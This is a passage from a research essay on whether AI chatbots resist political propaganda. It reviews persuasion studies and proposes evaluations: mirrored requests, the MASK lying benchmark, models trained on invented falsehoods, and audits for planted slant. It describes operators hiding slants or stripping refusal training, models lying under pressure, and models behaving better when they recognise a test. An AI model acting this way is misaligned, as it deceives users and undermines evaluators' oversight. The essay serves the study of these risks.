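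Truth had its largest advantage over falsehood in what people said they would post publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2 points. Hearing the case for it from Claude or Grok raised the share who would post in its favour by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. When the model followed its instructions, arguing against a theory changed people's posts about three times as much as arguing for it.

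Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. For ethical reasons they didn't let anyone publish a post, so the evidence is only about intentions to share. If the finding holds up, propagandists who rely on converts to spread the message will do worse than the changes in private belief suggest. They would need those converts less if they could talk to every voter through a chatbot.

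### Warnings about bias

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that people turn away from biased sources. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The chatbot had three replies to argue for the economists' view and was instructed not to fabricate evidence.

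Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the light warning and by 0.86 after the strong one, so the warnings cut persuasion by 23% and 28%. The 95% intervals are wide, at 9–35% and 16–40%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely abandoned the belief, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning.

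Participants who read the strong warning wrote more and argued back more than other participants did, rather than dismissing the chatbot and giving up. A general notice that AI systems may be biased, which named no party, had no detectable effect.

This supports premise 4 less than it first appears to, because the chatbot made the same case for the economists' view whether or not people had read a warning. People penalised it for a link to the other party, not for inaccuracy. DiGiuseppe and Robison also gave Democrats and Republicans opposite warnings about the same model, using only accurate information about Altman. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both warnings made the chatbot less persuasive. A propagandist could use true but misleading warnings like these to discredit a chatbot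 that is giving people accurate information.

Even the strong warning left 72% of the effect. If a campaign's total effect is the number of conversations multiplied by the effect of each, an operator everyone knows is biased could make up the loss by holding about 39% more conversations, since 1/0.72 is about 1.39. Those extra conversations might be hard to get, because people who read the warning were also somewhat less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

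### When nobody discloses the slant

An operator who hides a slant avoids even this loss, unless users notice it themselves. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that was secretly liberal, secretly conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Democrats who consulted the conservative model took 5.7 points of the budget away from education and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who consulted the liberal one took 6.6 points away from public safety and gave education 5.0 points more.

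People who recognised that the model was biased shifted their views about as much as those who didn't. That seems to conflict with the experiment on warnings, but Fisher and colleagues didn't randomly assign who would notice the bias, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways that hide an effect. Timing may also matter, because a reader warned first can argue back from the start, while one who notices the bias halfway through has already taken in some of the case. Knowing more about AI was weakly associated with being less influenced.

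The model in that study is very old, and the sample was small. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) also hid the chatbot's leaning from participants. It found measurable shifts in their decisions, but also a backlash among users whose values clashed with the chatbot's, so an operator can't count on a hidden slant working on everyone. Telling people that a machine wrote the text probably wouldn't protect them much, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

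### Whether the market punishes slant

Buyers mostly choose a model because it is useful. Vox and Hanania took this as a reason to expect the market to punish propaganda, and for crude propaganda they are probably right. Suppose a share s of a model's political answers is slanted, and a user has a probability c of checking any given answer and recognising a slant in it. On average she catches the model after

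1 / (s × c)

answers. In an invented example, c is one in twenty. If half the answers are slanted, she catches it after about 40. If only one in a hundred is slanted, it takes 2,000, which at ten political questions a week is nearly four years. If the operator uses misleading truths, c is lower still, because each statement survives a check.

A popular model has millions of users, so some of them will catch even a slight slant on the first day, which is roughly how the public learned about Grok's instructions. But everyone else then has to hear about the slant and believe the report, and they are in much the same position as people who read a warning. Some will be less easily persuaded, and may keep using the model because it is good at their work.

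An AI assistant's slight slant may also be more effective if the assistant is useful. Some people who work on AI safety imagine a politician who ignored her assistant's advice about an infrastructure bill and suffered badly for it. When the assistant later tells her that a trusted adviser is undermining her, she is inclined to listen. Others reply that human experts also have slants and agendas, and that democracies have survived their advice. This is reasonable as long as politicians can still follow the arguments and ask somebody else.

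Across the four conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Regular use may teach people where chatbots go wrong, in which case a useful assistant would make its audience more sceptical over time. But people who are harder to persuade may simply use AI more.

Some customers do react to politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison describe "QuitGPT", a campaign by left-wing organisers to get people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, but it was a response to political donations by AI companies and their executives, not to wrong answers. They also mention Trump's executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, under which companies that sell models to the government would have to measure political bias. A very large customer can use its buying power to reduce slant or to get the slant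 it prefers, depending on who decides what counts as neutral.

A slanted model may also lose only part of its audience, since people's responses to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines once they knew the source. A party that wants to keep its own supporters may not mind much if the other side stops listening.

### The case for small effects

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, think that fears about AI and persuasion will probably prove exaggerated. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news even if AI becomes widespread, and they expect lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion to remain difficult to produce.

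The laboratory results are consistent with this. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again months later, only 1.9 points of a conversation's effect remained on a 100-point scale. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. If that many voters each had one such persuasive conversation, the average opinion across all voters would have shifted by about 0.4 points months later. This estimate is probably too high, because few people who look up a candidate will have a conversation like the ones in the experiments.

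Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also point out that the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive the message is. This makes both claims in premise 4 less important. A mediocre argument that an assistant gives to fifty million people will persuade more people than a brilliant one on a website that few people visit, whichever argument is true.

Propaganda can work without changing minds, which is the main difficulty for the sceptics. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another. They increased signing mainly among people who already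 supported the cause, but changed opinions mostly among people who didn't.

The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the versions of the chatbot, the effects on opinions and signatures were essentially uncorrelated (0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero). Giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Audiences may reward well-informed argument when they form opinions, but they don't seem to reward it in the same way when they decide whether to act. This is consistent with Ellul's view that propaganda aims at action.

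Signing a petition takes little effort, and these participants were paid, so the sceptics' doubts about laboratory settings apply here too. Nyhan and colleagues make an exception for governments. They expect some of the largest political effects where a regime controls the development of AI and builds its preferred account into the technology. Audiences there may have no other assistant to use.

### Elections in 2024 and 2026

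*Not the AI election* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that AI-generated falsehoods did not flood the 2024 American presidential election, although many people had expected them to. False claims about voting still spread widely, but mostly through old methods such as text posts and images taken out of context. The AI-generated material that spread furthest illustrated stories already in circulation. For instance, after Trump and his running mate falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets, people made AI images to go with the claim. It's hard to see this as an audience rewarding truth, since the claim about pets had already spread without AI.

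The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 AI-generated adverts in the midterm elections of November 2026. It estimated the spending on them at over $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) says that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One advert showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, hiding in a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians, but he won.

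Strategists and voters said the adverts failed because they were crude. A Democratic strategist told NHPR they were often absurd, and a programmer in Texas said that when he sees an AI advert, he concludes its makers don't care about their work. These comments fit the idea that audiences punish obvious propaganda, but they are opinions, and nobody measured the adverts' effect. The Democrats won a landslide that many polls had predicted, so Republicans would probably have lost many of these races with any kind of advert. In Texas, Ken Paxton won the Republican Senate primary after an AI-generated advert showed his opponent dancing with a Democrat. He later lost the general election to James Talarico, who was also a target of AI adverts. Neither result shows whether the adverts helped Paxton.

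Foreign operations mostly struggled to find an audience. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, three groups of X accounts linked to China drew most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger, which targeted the American, Israeli and French elections at once, produced more than 150,000 posts and used over 1,000 automated accounts to boost them. Experts told CNA that some operations may still be undiscovered. One of them, Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, thinks the greater danger is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure.

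Most of the midterm evidence is about adverts and fake accounts, so it is of little help in judging a slight slant in an assistant that people use for other things. In a survey reported by The Standard, only 1% of people called AI their most credible source of election information, yet about two in five had already received election details from an AI summary in a search engine. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has launched a platform that tracks models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them, and the Center for Campaign Innovation, on the right, has studied which sources the models cite most often. Any slant these efforts produce would reach voters through ordinary searches and would not appear in a count of AI-generated adverts.

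## How the claims could be tested

Nobody can detect a slight slant in an assistant's answers from election results, because nobody knows how the same people would have voted if the assistant had answered differently. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving copies of one model different instructions, or by giving similar groups of people different answers to read. Six designs, some already partly carried out, would test separate parts of the claim that AI systems resist systematic lying. Experimenters should publish beforehand which result would count against the claim, since both sides have found it easy to explain Grok's behaviour after the fact.

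### The same request for opposite sides

The simplest design uses mirrored requests. A tester asks a model, in matching words, for a leaflet in favour of a tax cut and another against it, then compares the two. This reveals slant but not lying. To test for both, the tester needs requests for conclusions that the evidence supports and for conclusions that it contradicts, in equal numbers for each side.

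The table gives invented results for three models, as the percentage of requests for which each wrote a committed piece:

| Model | True, left-wing | True, right-wing | False, left-wing | False, right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Obliging | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Partisan | 95 | 60 | 70 | 5 |

Resistance to falsehood is the average for true conclusions minus the average for false ones. It is 90 points for the honest model, zero for the obliging one and 40 for the partisan one. Slant is the left-wing average minus the right-wing average, which is 50 points for the partisan model and zero for the other two. If AI systems resist systematic lying, real models should score like the honest one even when an operator's system prompt tells them to take a side. Scores like the obliging model's would be evidence against such resistance.

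Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests of slant, but neither test separates true conclusions from false ones. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, asking for writing such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies in each pair matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The test conditions were not quite equal, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their makers' system prompts, and Claude's included an instruction to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt.

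Newer Claude models have done about as well or better. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In its July 2026 system card (a published safety report) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that the model treated the two sides more equally than Opus 4.8 did, especially in persuasive essays. Opus 4.8 more often wrote a fuller case for one side or attached disclaimers to only one of the two essays.

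A high score is good evidence of equal treatment, but the obliging model in the table would get one too. An honest model might even score lower, because when the evidence for one side is weak, its replies will differ in the strength of their evidence. A model could remove that difference by inventing evidence for the weaker side.

Letting a Claude model grade Claude also invites suspicion. Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user asked. Agreement between graders is only partly reassuring, because two models can make the same mistake, as Grok and Perplexity did about the Chinese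 cargo planes.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic comes in five wordings, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For example, a charged liberal question about the Mexican border includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and a charged conservative one includes "our country is being invaded". One of OpenAI's own models scored the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as presenting political opinions as its own, covering only one side or amplifying the user's anger. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones.

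OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Because the total includes replies about subjects such as recipes and computer code, the rate among political replies would be higher. If one reply in a thousand concerned politics, 0.01% of all replies would be a tenth of the political ones. The test also left out web search, which Parikh identified as the likely source of Grok's preference for Republicans.

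Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that companies shouldn't grade their own models' politics. He and two colleagues, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, instead asked a representative sample of Americans to judge whether models' answers were slanted, and which way. Respondents saw a noticeable left-wing slant in every major model except Gemini, and the strongest slant in Grok. Even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models for which Hall gives results by party.

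Grok was the most slanted model in Hall's survey and among the most even-handed in Anthropic's test, and both results may be right. Anthropic measured whether a model serves users on both sides equally well when they request something partisan. Hall measured how slanted an answer seems when the question takes no side. A tester needs both measures, because a model that writes equally good leaflets for both sides may still lean one way in its ordinary answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral and that more users trusted the result, so the lean is easy to change, at least in that direction.

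### Answers with and without pressure

Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark to test whether a model contradicts what it would otherwise say, which mirrored requests don't show. The same procedure could be used to test a model that has political instructions from an operator.

For each of about 1,500 examples, Ren and colleagues first give the model a prompt that puts some pressure on it to state a falsehood. They then ask it the same factual question three times in neutral words. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions to check that the model's answers are consistent. A second model identifies what each reply claims, and an ordinary program compares the claims. A reply that makes no claim counts as an evasion.

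*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later study, uses the benchmark and lists its six kinds of situation. All six could easily arise within a week at a government press office. One concerns well-known facts. In another, the system prompt gives the model facts privately and encourages it to tell the user something else. In the other four, the model has to defend a falsehood it has already told, supply figures, continue a draft that contains a falsehood, or write disinformation on request.

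The automatic scoring is fairly reliable. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its role after it had replied and asked whether it had lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. With this much error, a gap of two or three points between models means little, but the best and worst models of early 2025 were more than 36 points apart.

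To test resistance to propaganda, a tester would use a system prompt to instruct one copy of a model to defend a government's record. A second copy would get a prompt of similar length, instructing it to act as the same government's press officer but to be accurate. The tester would measure how much more often the first copy contradicts its own neutral answers than the second does. The tester should also record whom each false statement favours, because a model that makes mistakes in both directions is not lying systematically. Few extra contradictions across hundreds of topics would count in favour of resistance, while a large excess that consistently favours the government would count against it.

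Testers can calculate a model's lying rate over all the questions or only over those on which it has a consistent belief and so could lie. The choice can change which model looks more honest. In an invented example, model A has a consistent belief on 90 of 100 questions and lies about 36 of them, while model B has one on 50 and lies about 30. B looks more honest over all the questions, with a lying rate of 30% against A's 36%. But A looks more honest over the questions on which each model could lie, with a rate of 40% against B's 60%. The benchmark's main score uses all the questions, so testers should publish both figures.

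If retraining has also changed the model's neutral answers, the tester has to compare the model with a copy from before the retraining, and the operator may be the only one who has that copy.

Developers could use the same set-up to test whether they can restrain their customers. Ren and colleagues put an instruction to be honest before the system prompt in each example, which raised honesty by 12.2 points in one Llama 2 model and 8.8 in another. On this evidence, a single sentence from the developer would not stop customers from making a model lie, though these models are very old and newer ones may follow such an instruction much better.

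### Copies trained on falsehoods

If premise 3 is right, a model should get worse in other ways when its operator imposes a false view of the world on it. The well-known failures of Grok and Gemini can't be used to test this, because nobody has a copy of either model that is identical except for that treatment.

Researchers could make such copies from a small model that they keep on their own machines and never release. They would invent a country with a budget, a railway and a disputed border clash, and train every copy on the same consistent documents about it. The researchers would know the truth about the country because they made it up, and a model that lies about an invented country is no use to a real propagandist. Each copy would then get further documents, with the share that contradicts the original record in the government's favour set at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100%.

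The copies at 0% are the comparison group and receive as much text as the others. Another group should get documents that contain as many errors as the slanted ones but favour nobody. If this group deteriorates as much as the slanted copies, the damage comes from inconsistent text rather than politics.

Hanania's version of the premise predicts that scores in mathematics and programming will fall as the share of falsehood rises. Krugman's predicts spill-over, which the researchers could measure with open questions like those Betley and colleagues used. They should also test whether each copy's answers are consistent, for example by checking whether the profit it reports for the railway fits its figures for ticket sales and wages. If the copies at 100% are as able, well-behaved and consistent as those at 0%, premise 3 is wrong about falsehoods of this kind.

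The kind of falsehood matters, so the researchers should compare a false account of who fired first at the border with a false budget total that contradicts dozens of other figures. The studies of implanted facts suggest that the false total will be harder to sustain. But an invented country has no extremist literature, so this design can't fully test Krugman's idea that certain political claims bring hateful views with them.

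Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, may support Hanania's claim. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave Arya and six other chatbots two political quizzes, asking each question three times. Arya gave conservative answers to almost everything, but its answers to 42.5% of the 80 questions varied between attempts, and it sometimes scrambled the words, producing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". The slant may have damaged it, or Gab may have trained it clumsily. Nobody can tell which without a copy that Gab trained equally clumsily towards the centre. Arya is also limited as evidence because holding conservative opinions is different from holding false beliefs.

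### Beliefs after reading true statements

MASK doesn't test for omissions, so the press office with the tram line would pass it. A test for statements that are true but misleading has to score what readers believe after reading them.

Researchers would randomly assign people to read a balanced briefing about the tram line, a model's ordinary answer about it, or the same model's answer when told to favour the mayor using only true statements. Fact-checkers would remove any false sentences from both answers. Participants would then estimate what the line cost, how many people use it and how likely it is to have been worth the money. Researchers would measure how far the estimates of each answer's readers were from those of the briefing's readers. In the earlier example of the ten facts, a trusting reader's confidence in the policy would be 94% instead of 20%, a gap of 74 points.

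A large gap would mean that a refusal to lie gives the public little protection. If the gap is small, readers can recognize when facts have been chosen selectively, and a rule against false statements protects them fairly well. Researchers could measure how much suspicion helps by telling only some readers which person or group ordered the answer.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) explains why it would be a mistake to judge an answer by how far it moves people from their original views. A developer could train a model to have no effect on anybody's vote, but the model would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop people from changing their minds. Stray describes an early 2024 experiment in which talking politics with several models made people a little more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. In his view, that shift isn't proof of bias,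 because it matters whether good arguments or omissions caused it.

The design depends on a briefing that somebody has to write. Stray's method is to survey people on each side about whether a text fairly includes their view among others. The best text is the one with the highest approval rate among those that both sides approve equally. A briefing approved by 55% of each side therefore beats one approved by 80% of one side and 30% of the other.

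### A slanted system against an honest one

Premise 4 is about what happens when people can choose between sources. The conspiracy experiments gave the correcting chatbot unusual advantages, so a fairer test would put people into four groups: one would talk to a slanted system, one to an honest system, one to both in random order, and one to a chatbot about something unrelated to politics. Neither system would be given information about the other.

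Suppose the slanted system alone raises support for a policy by 10 points and the honest one alone lowers it by 10. If truth has no advantage, support among people who talk to both should end up roughly where it started. If it ends well below that point, the honest system had the advantage, which is evidence for premise 4. If it ends well above, the slanted system had the advantage.

In a longer version, people would keep both assistants for several weeks, using them for recipes and spreadsheets as well as politics, and researchers would record which one they went on using. In half the cases, the slanted assistant should also be the better one at everyday work. This would show whether users notice the slant and whether they leave a useful system because of it. Hall's survey is encouraging because Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers that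 people judged unslanted. But it can't show what happens when the slant is too subtle to notice.

Contests of this kind need many participants, because opinions vary a lot from person to person. If σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ the smallest difference worth detecting, each group needs about

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

people. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ if it exists (statisticians call this 80% power). With a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale and a difference of 2 points, n is about 2,450 per group, or 9,800 people for all four groups. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take four times as many.

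The experiment needs far fewer participants if researchers also ask for their opinions before the conversation. If the ratings before and after have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first rating multiplies n, the number of people needed per group, by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, about 880 people per group are enough. If only half the participants return for a follow-up after a month, the researchers need twice as many at the start.

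A finding of "no difference" does not rule out a small difference. With 2,450 people per group and no adjustment, the 95% interval extends about 1.4 points in each direction, so the slanted system could have a real advantage of one point even if the measured difference is zero. The formula also applies to trained models. If identically trained copies typically differ by one point on a mathematics test, a researcher needs about 16 copies per group to detect a loss of one point.

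### Searching for a planted slant

If an operator can hide a slant indefinitely, users can't punish the operator for it. An audit would measure how well outsiders can find a hidden slant. A research group would take ten copies of a model and toss a coin for each to decide whether to give it a slant. The group could plant the slant through the training examples, the system prompt or the list of sources. Some slants should be broad, and others as narrow as saying nothing about prisons. Independent teams would then say which copies have a slant, on what subject and in whose favour. A team that guessed would have about a 1% chance of correctly identifying whether each copy had a slant for at least nine of the ten.

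The test would compare teams with different levels of access. Some would have only a chat window, as a member of the public does. Others could also read the system prompt and see the sources, and a third group would have the model's parameters and training data. If teams with only a chat window find most of the slants, an operator runs a real risk of exposure, and premise 4 looks stronger. If teams succeed only with the training data, the public depends on the operator's willingness to share it.

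A chat window alone may be enough for a broad slant but is unlikely to be enough for a narrow one. If a share s of a model's answers is slanted, the chance that n random questions turn up at least one slanted answer is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If one question in a hundred draws a slanted answer, auditors need to ask about 300 randomly chosen questions to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. If the share is one in ten thousand, they need about 30,000. They then have to recognise the slanted answer and repeat the question to rule out an accident. They would do better to start from a list of subjects on which the operator has something to gain than to choose questions at random.

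Political quizzes are a poor way to test an AI system for slant. In the Brookings test, Truth Social's search tool gave quiz answers that placed it on the left, so an auditor who relied on the quizzes would have missed the conservative slant evident in its list of sources. Grok scored further to the right on one quiz than it had in an earlier study, while the other quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

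Brookings also complains that the industry has no shared test of political bias, and that outsiders can't tell whether anyone independent has audited the companies' own tests. Anthropic has at least published the requests used in its test and its instructions to the graders, so others can repeat it.

### Whether a neutral standard exists

Some of these designs assume that testers can recognise a balanced text. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. It argues that the middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, and that declining to take a position helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can settle the matter by looking at consequences, which are uncertain, or at intentions, which are hidden. Developers also build models from text and human judgments that already lean one way or another.

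The same researchers think neutrality can be a matter of degree and describe eight ways to approximate it. For example, a model can refuse to answer, set out every reasonable view, or label its own slant. Each has a drawback. Setting out every view can make a weak claim look respectable. Refusals treat the sides equally only if the model refuses both, and nobody can check that from a single conversation.

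The objection weakens some designs much more than others. It matters most for the balanced briefing and for mirrored requests, where somebody must decide whether two requests are equivalent. Comparing a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure requires agreement about facts, but not about balance. In the invented-country test, researchers can check answers against a record they wrote themselves, and an auditor can compare a slanted copy of a model with the original.

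Stray's surveys make the briefing less arbitrary, but he expects little agreement on the most bitterly disputed subjects. People on both sides of a conflict tend to see even careful reporting as hostile to them. Perhaps only 20% of each side would approve of the best available text on a question such as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. Someone also has to decide which views are common enough to count as a side.

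An answer that people approve of can also be inaccurate. Hall recalls that in February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini declined to choose. Testers should therefore sort questions beforehand into those that evidence can answer and those that depend on values, and demand accuracy on the first kind. People will dispute some of the sorting, so testers should also report the results without the disputed questions.

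### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when its input looks like a test. Anthropic found elevated levels of this "evaluation awareness" in Claude Opus 5, though lower than in some other recent models. The company thinks this probably did not seriously distort its safety assessment, which drew on real working sessions. A model that can recognise an artificial coding task can presumably also tell when a request for a political leaflet was made up for a test, though Anthropic was not looking at political slant.

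Ren and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by having people write their scenarios, without placeholder names like "ABC Company" and "John Doe" that make a prompt look like an exercise. A tester can also measure the problem by giving a model the same request in an obviously artificial form and in a realistic one. If the model lies more in response to the realistic version, the published lying rates are too low. Samples of real conversations, such as OpenAI's, are better still, but usually only the developer has them.

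Developers can recognise a test too, and train their models to do well on it. MASK keeps 500 of its examples private partly for this reason. A developer may also make a test useless without trying to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4 usually answered the Brookings quizzes, but its successor mostly refused. A refusal reveals little about what the model would write for a campaign.

### Ordinary users and determined operators

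Most published tests measure a model's default behaviour. Anthropic's standards of even-handedness apply to its own products. According to a footnote in its account, customers who build on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values, within the company's usage policy. A score of 95% therefore depends on Anthropic's instructions as well as on its model.

Anthropic's test of influence campaigns better approximates what a determined operator would do. A model runs a simulated campaign on several social media platforms, either to discourage people from voting or to inflame divisions within a country. The fully trained models refused. Anthropic then tested "helpful-only" versions, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests. At the highest difficulty, the helpful-only Opus 5 had a median score of 23.5 out of 32 for discouraging voting and 26 for inflaming divisions. Anthropic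 judges that the model would still need substantial human direction in a real operation.

The two versions differ mainly in their training to refuse, so the result is strong evidence that the refusals come from a developer's choices. An owner who wanted a propagandist could leave that training out. The result also counts heavily against the strong version of the claim about resistance, at least for a model's willingness. It is weaker evidence about success, because no real person read the posts and the score reflects how well the model carried out the campaign.

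An evaluation should report attempts, which Kowal and colleagues counted, separately from effects, which the Hackenburg studies measured. Multiplying the two gives the average effect of a request:

average effect = share of requests attempted × effect when attempted.

Researchers should run each of the designs above at least twice, once with the model as its developer supplies it and once after a skilled team has tried hard to make it comply. Suppose one model attempts 20% of requests and shifts opinion by 15 points when it does, for an average effect of 3 points, while another attempts every request and shifts opinion by 5 points. The second does more harm in ordinary use, but the first is more dangerous if an operator can remove its refusals.

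### Consent and debriefing

Experiments on real readers may leave them with false beliefs. In the conspiracy experiments, correcting participants within minutes undid the damage, but researchers can't do that if they want to know whether an effect lasts a month. They could choose policies that won't be voted on soon, or use the invented country. They could also correct half the participants immediately and the rest at the follow-up. None of these options is ideal, since people care less about a railway in an invented country than about their own taxes.

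Participants should know beforehand that they may read slanted answers, though the warning could weaken the effect researchers want to measure. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice about AI bias had no detectable effect, so a consent form could use similarly general wording. Researchers could then explain the details afterwards.

After that explanation, people should be free to withdraw their answers. The people the slanted system persuaded most may be the most embarrassed, and if they withdraw more often than others, the slant's effect will look smaller than it was. Researchers can at least report how many people in each group withdrew their answers.
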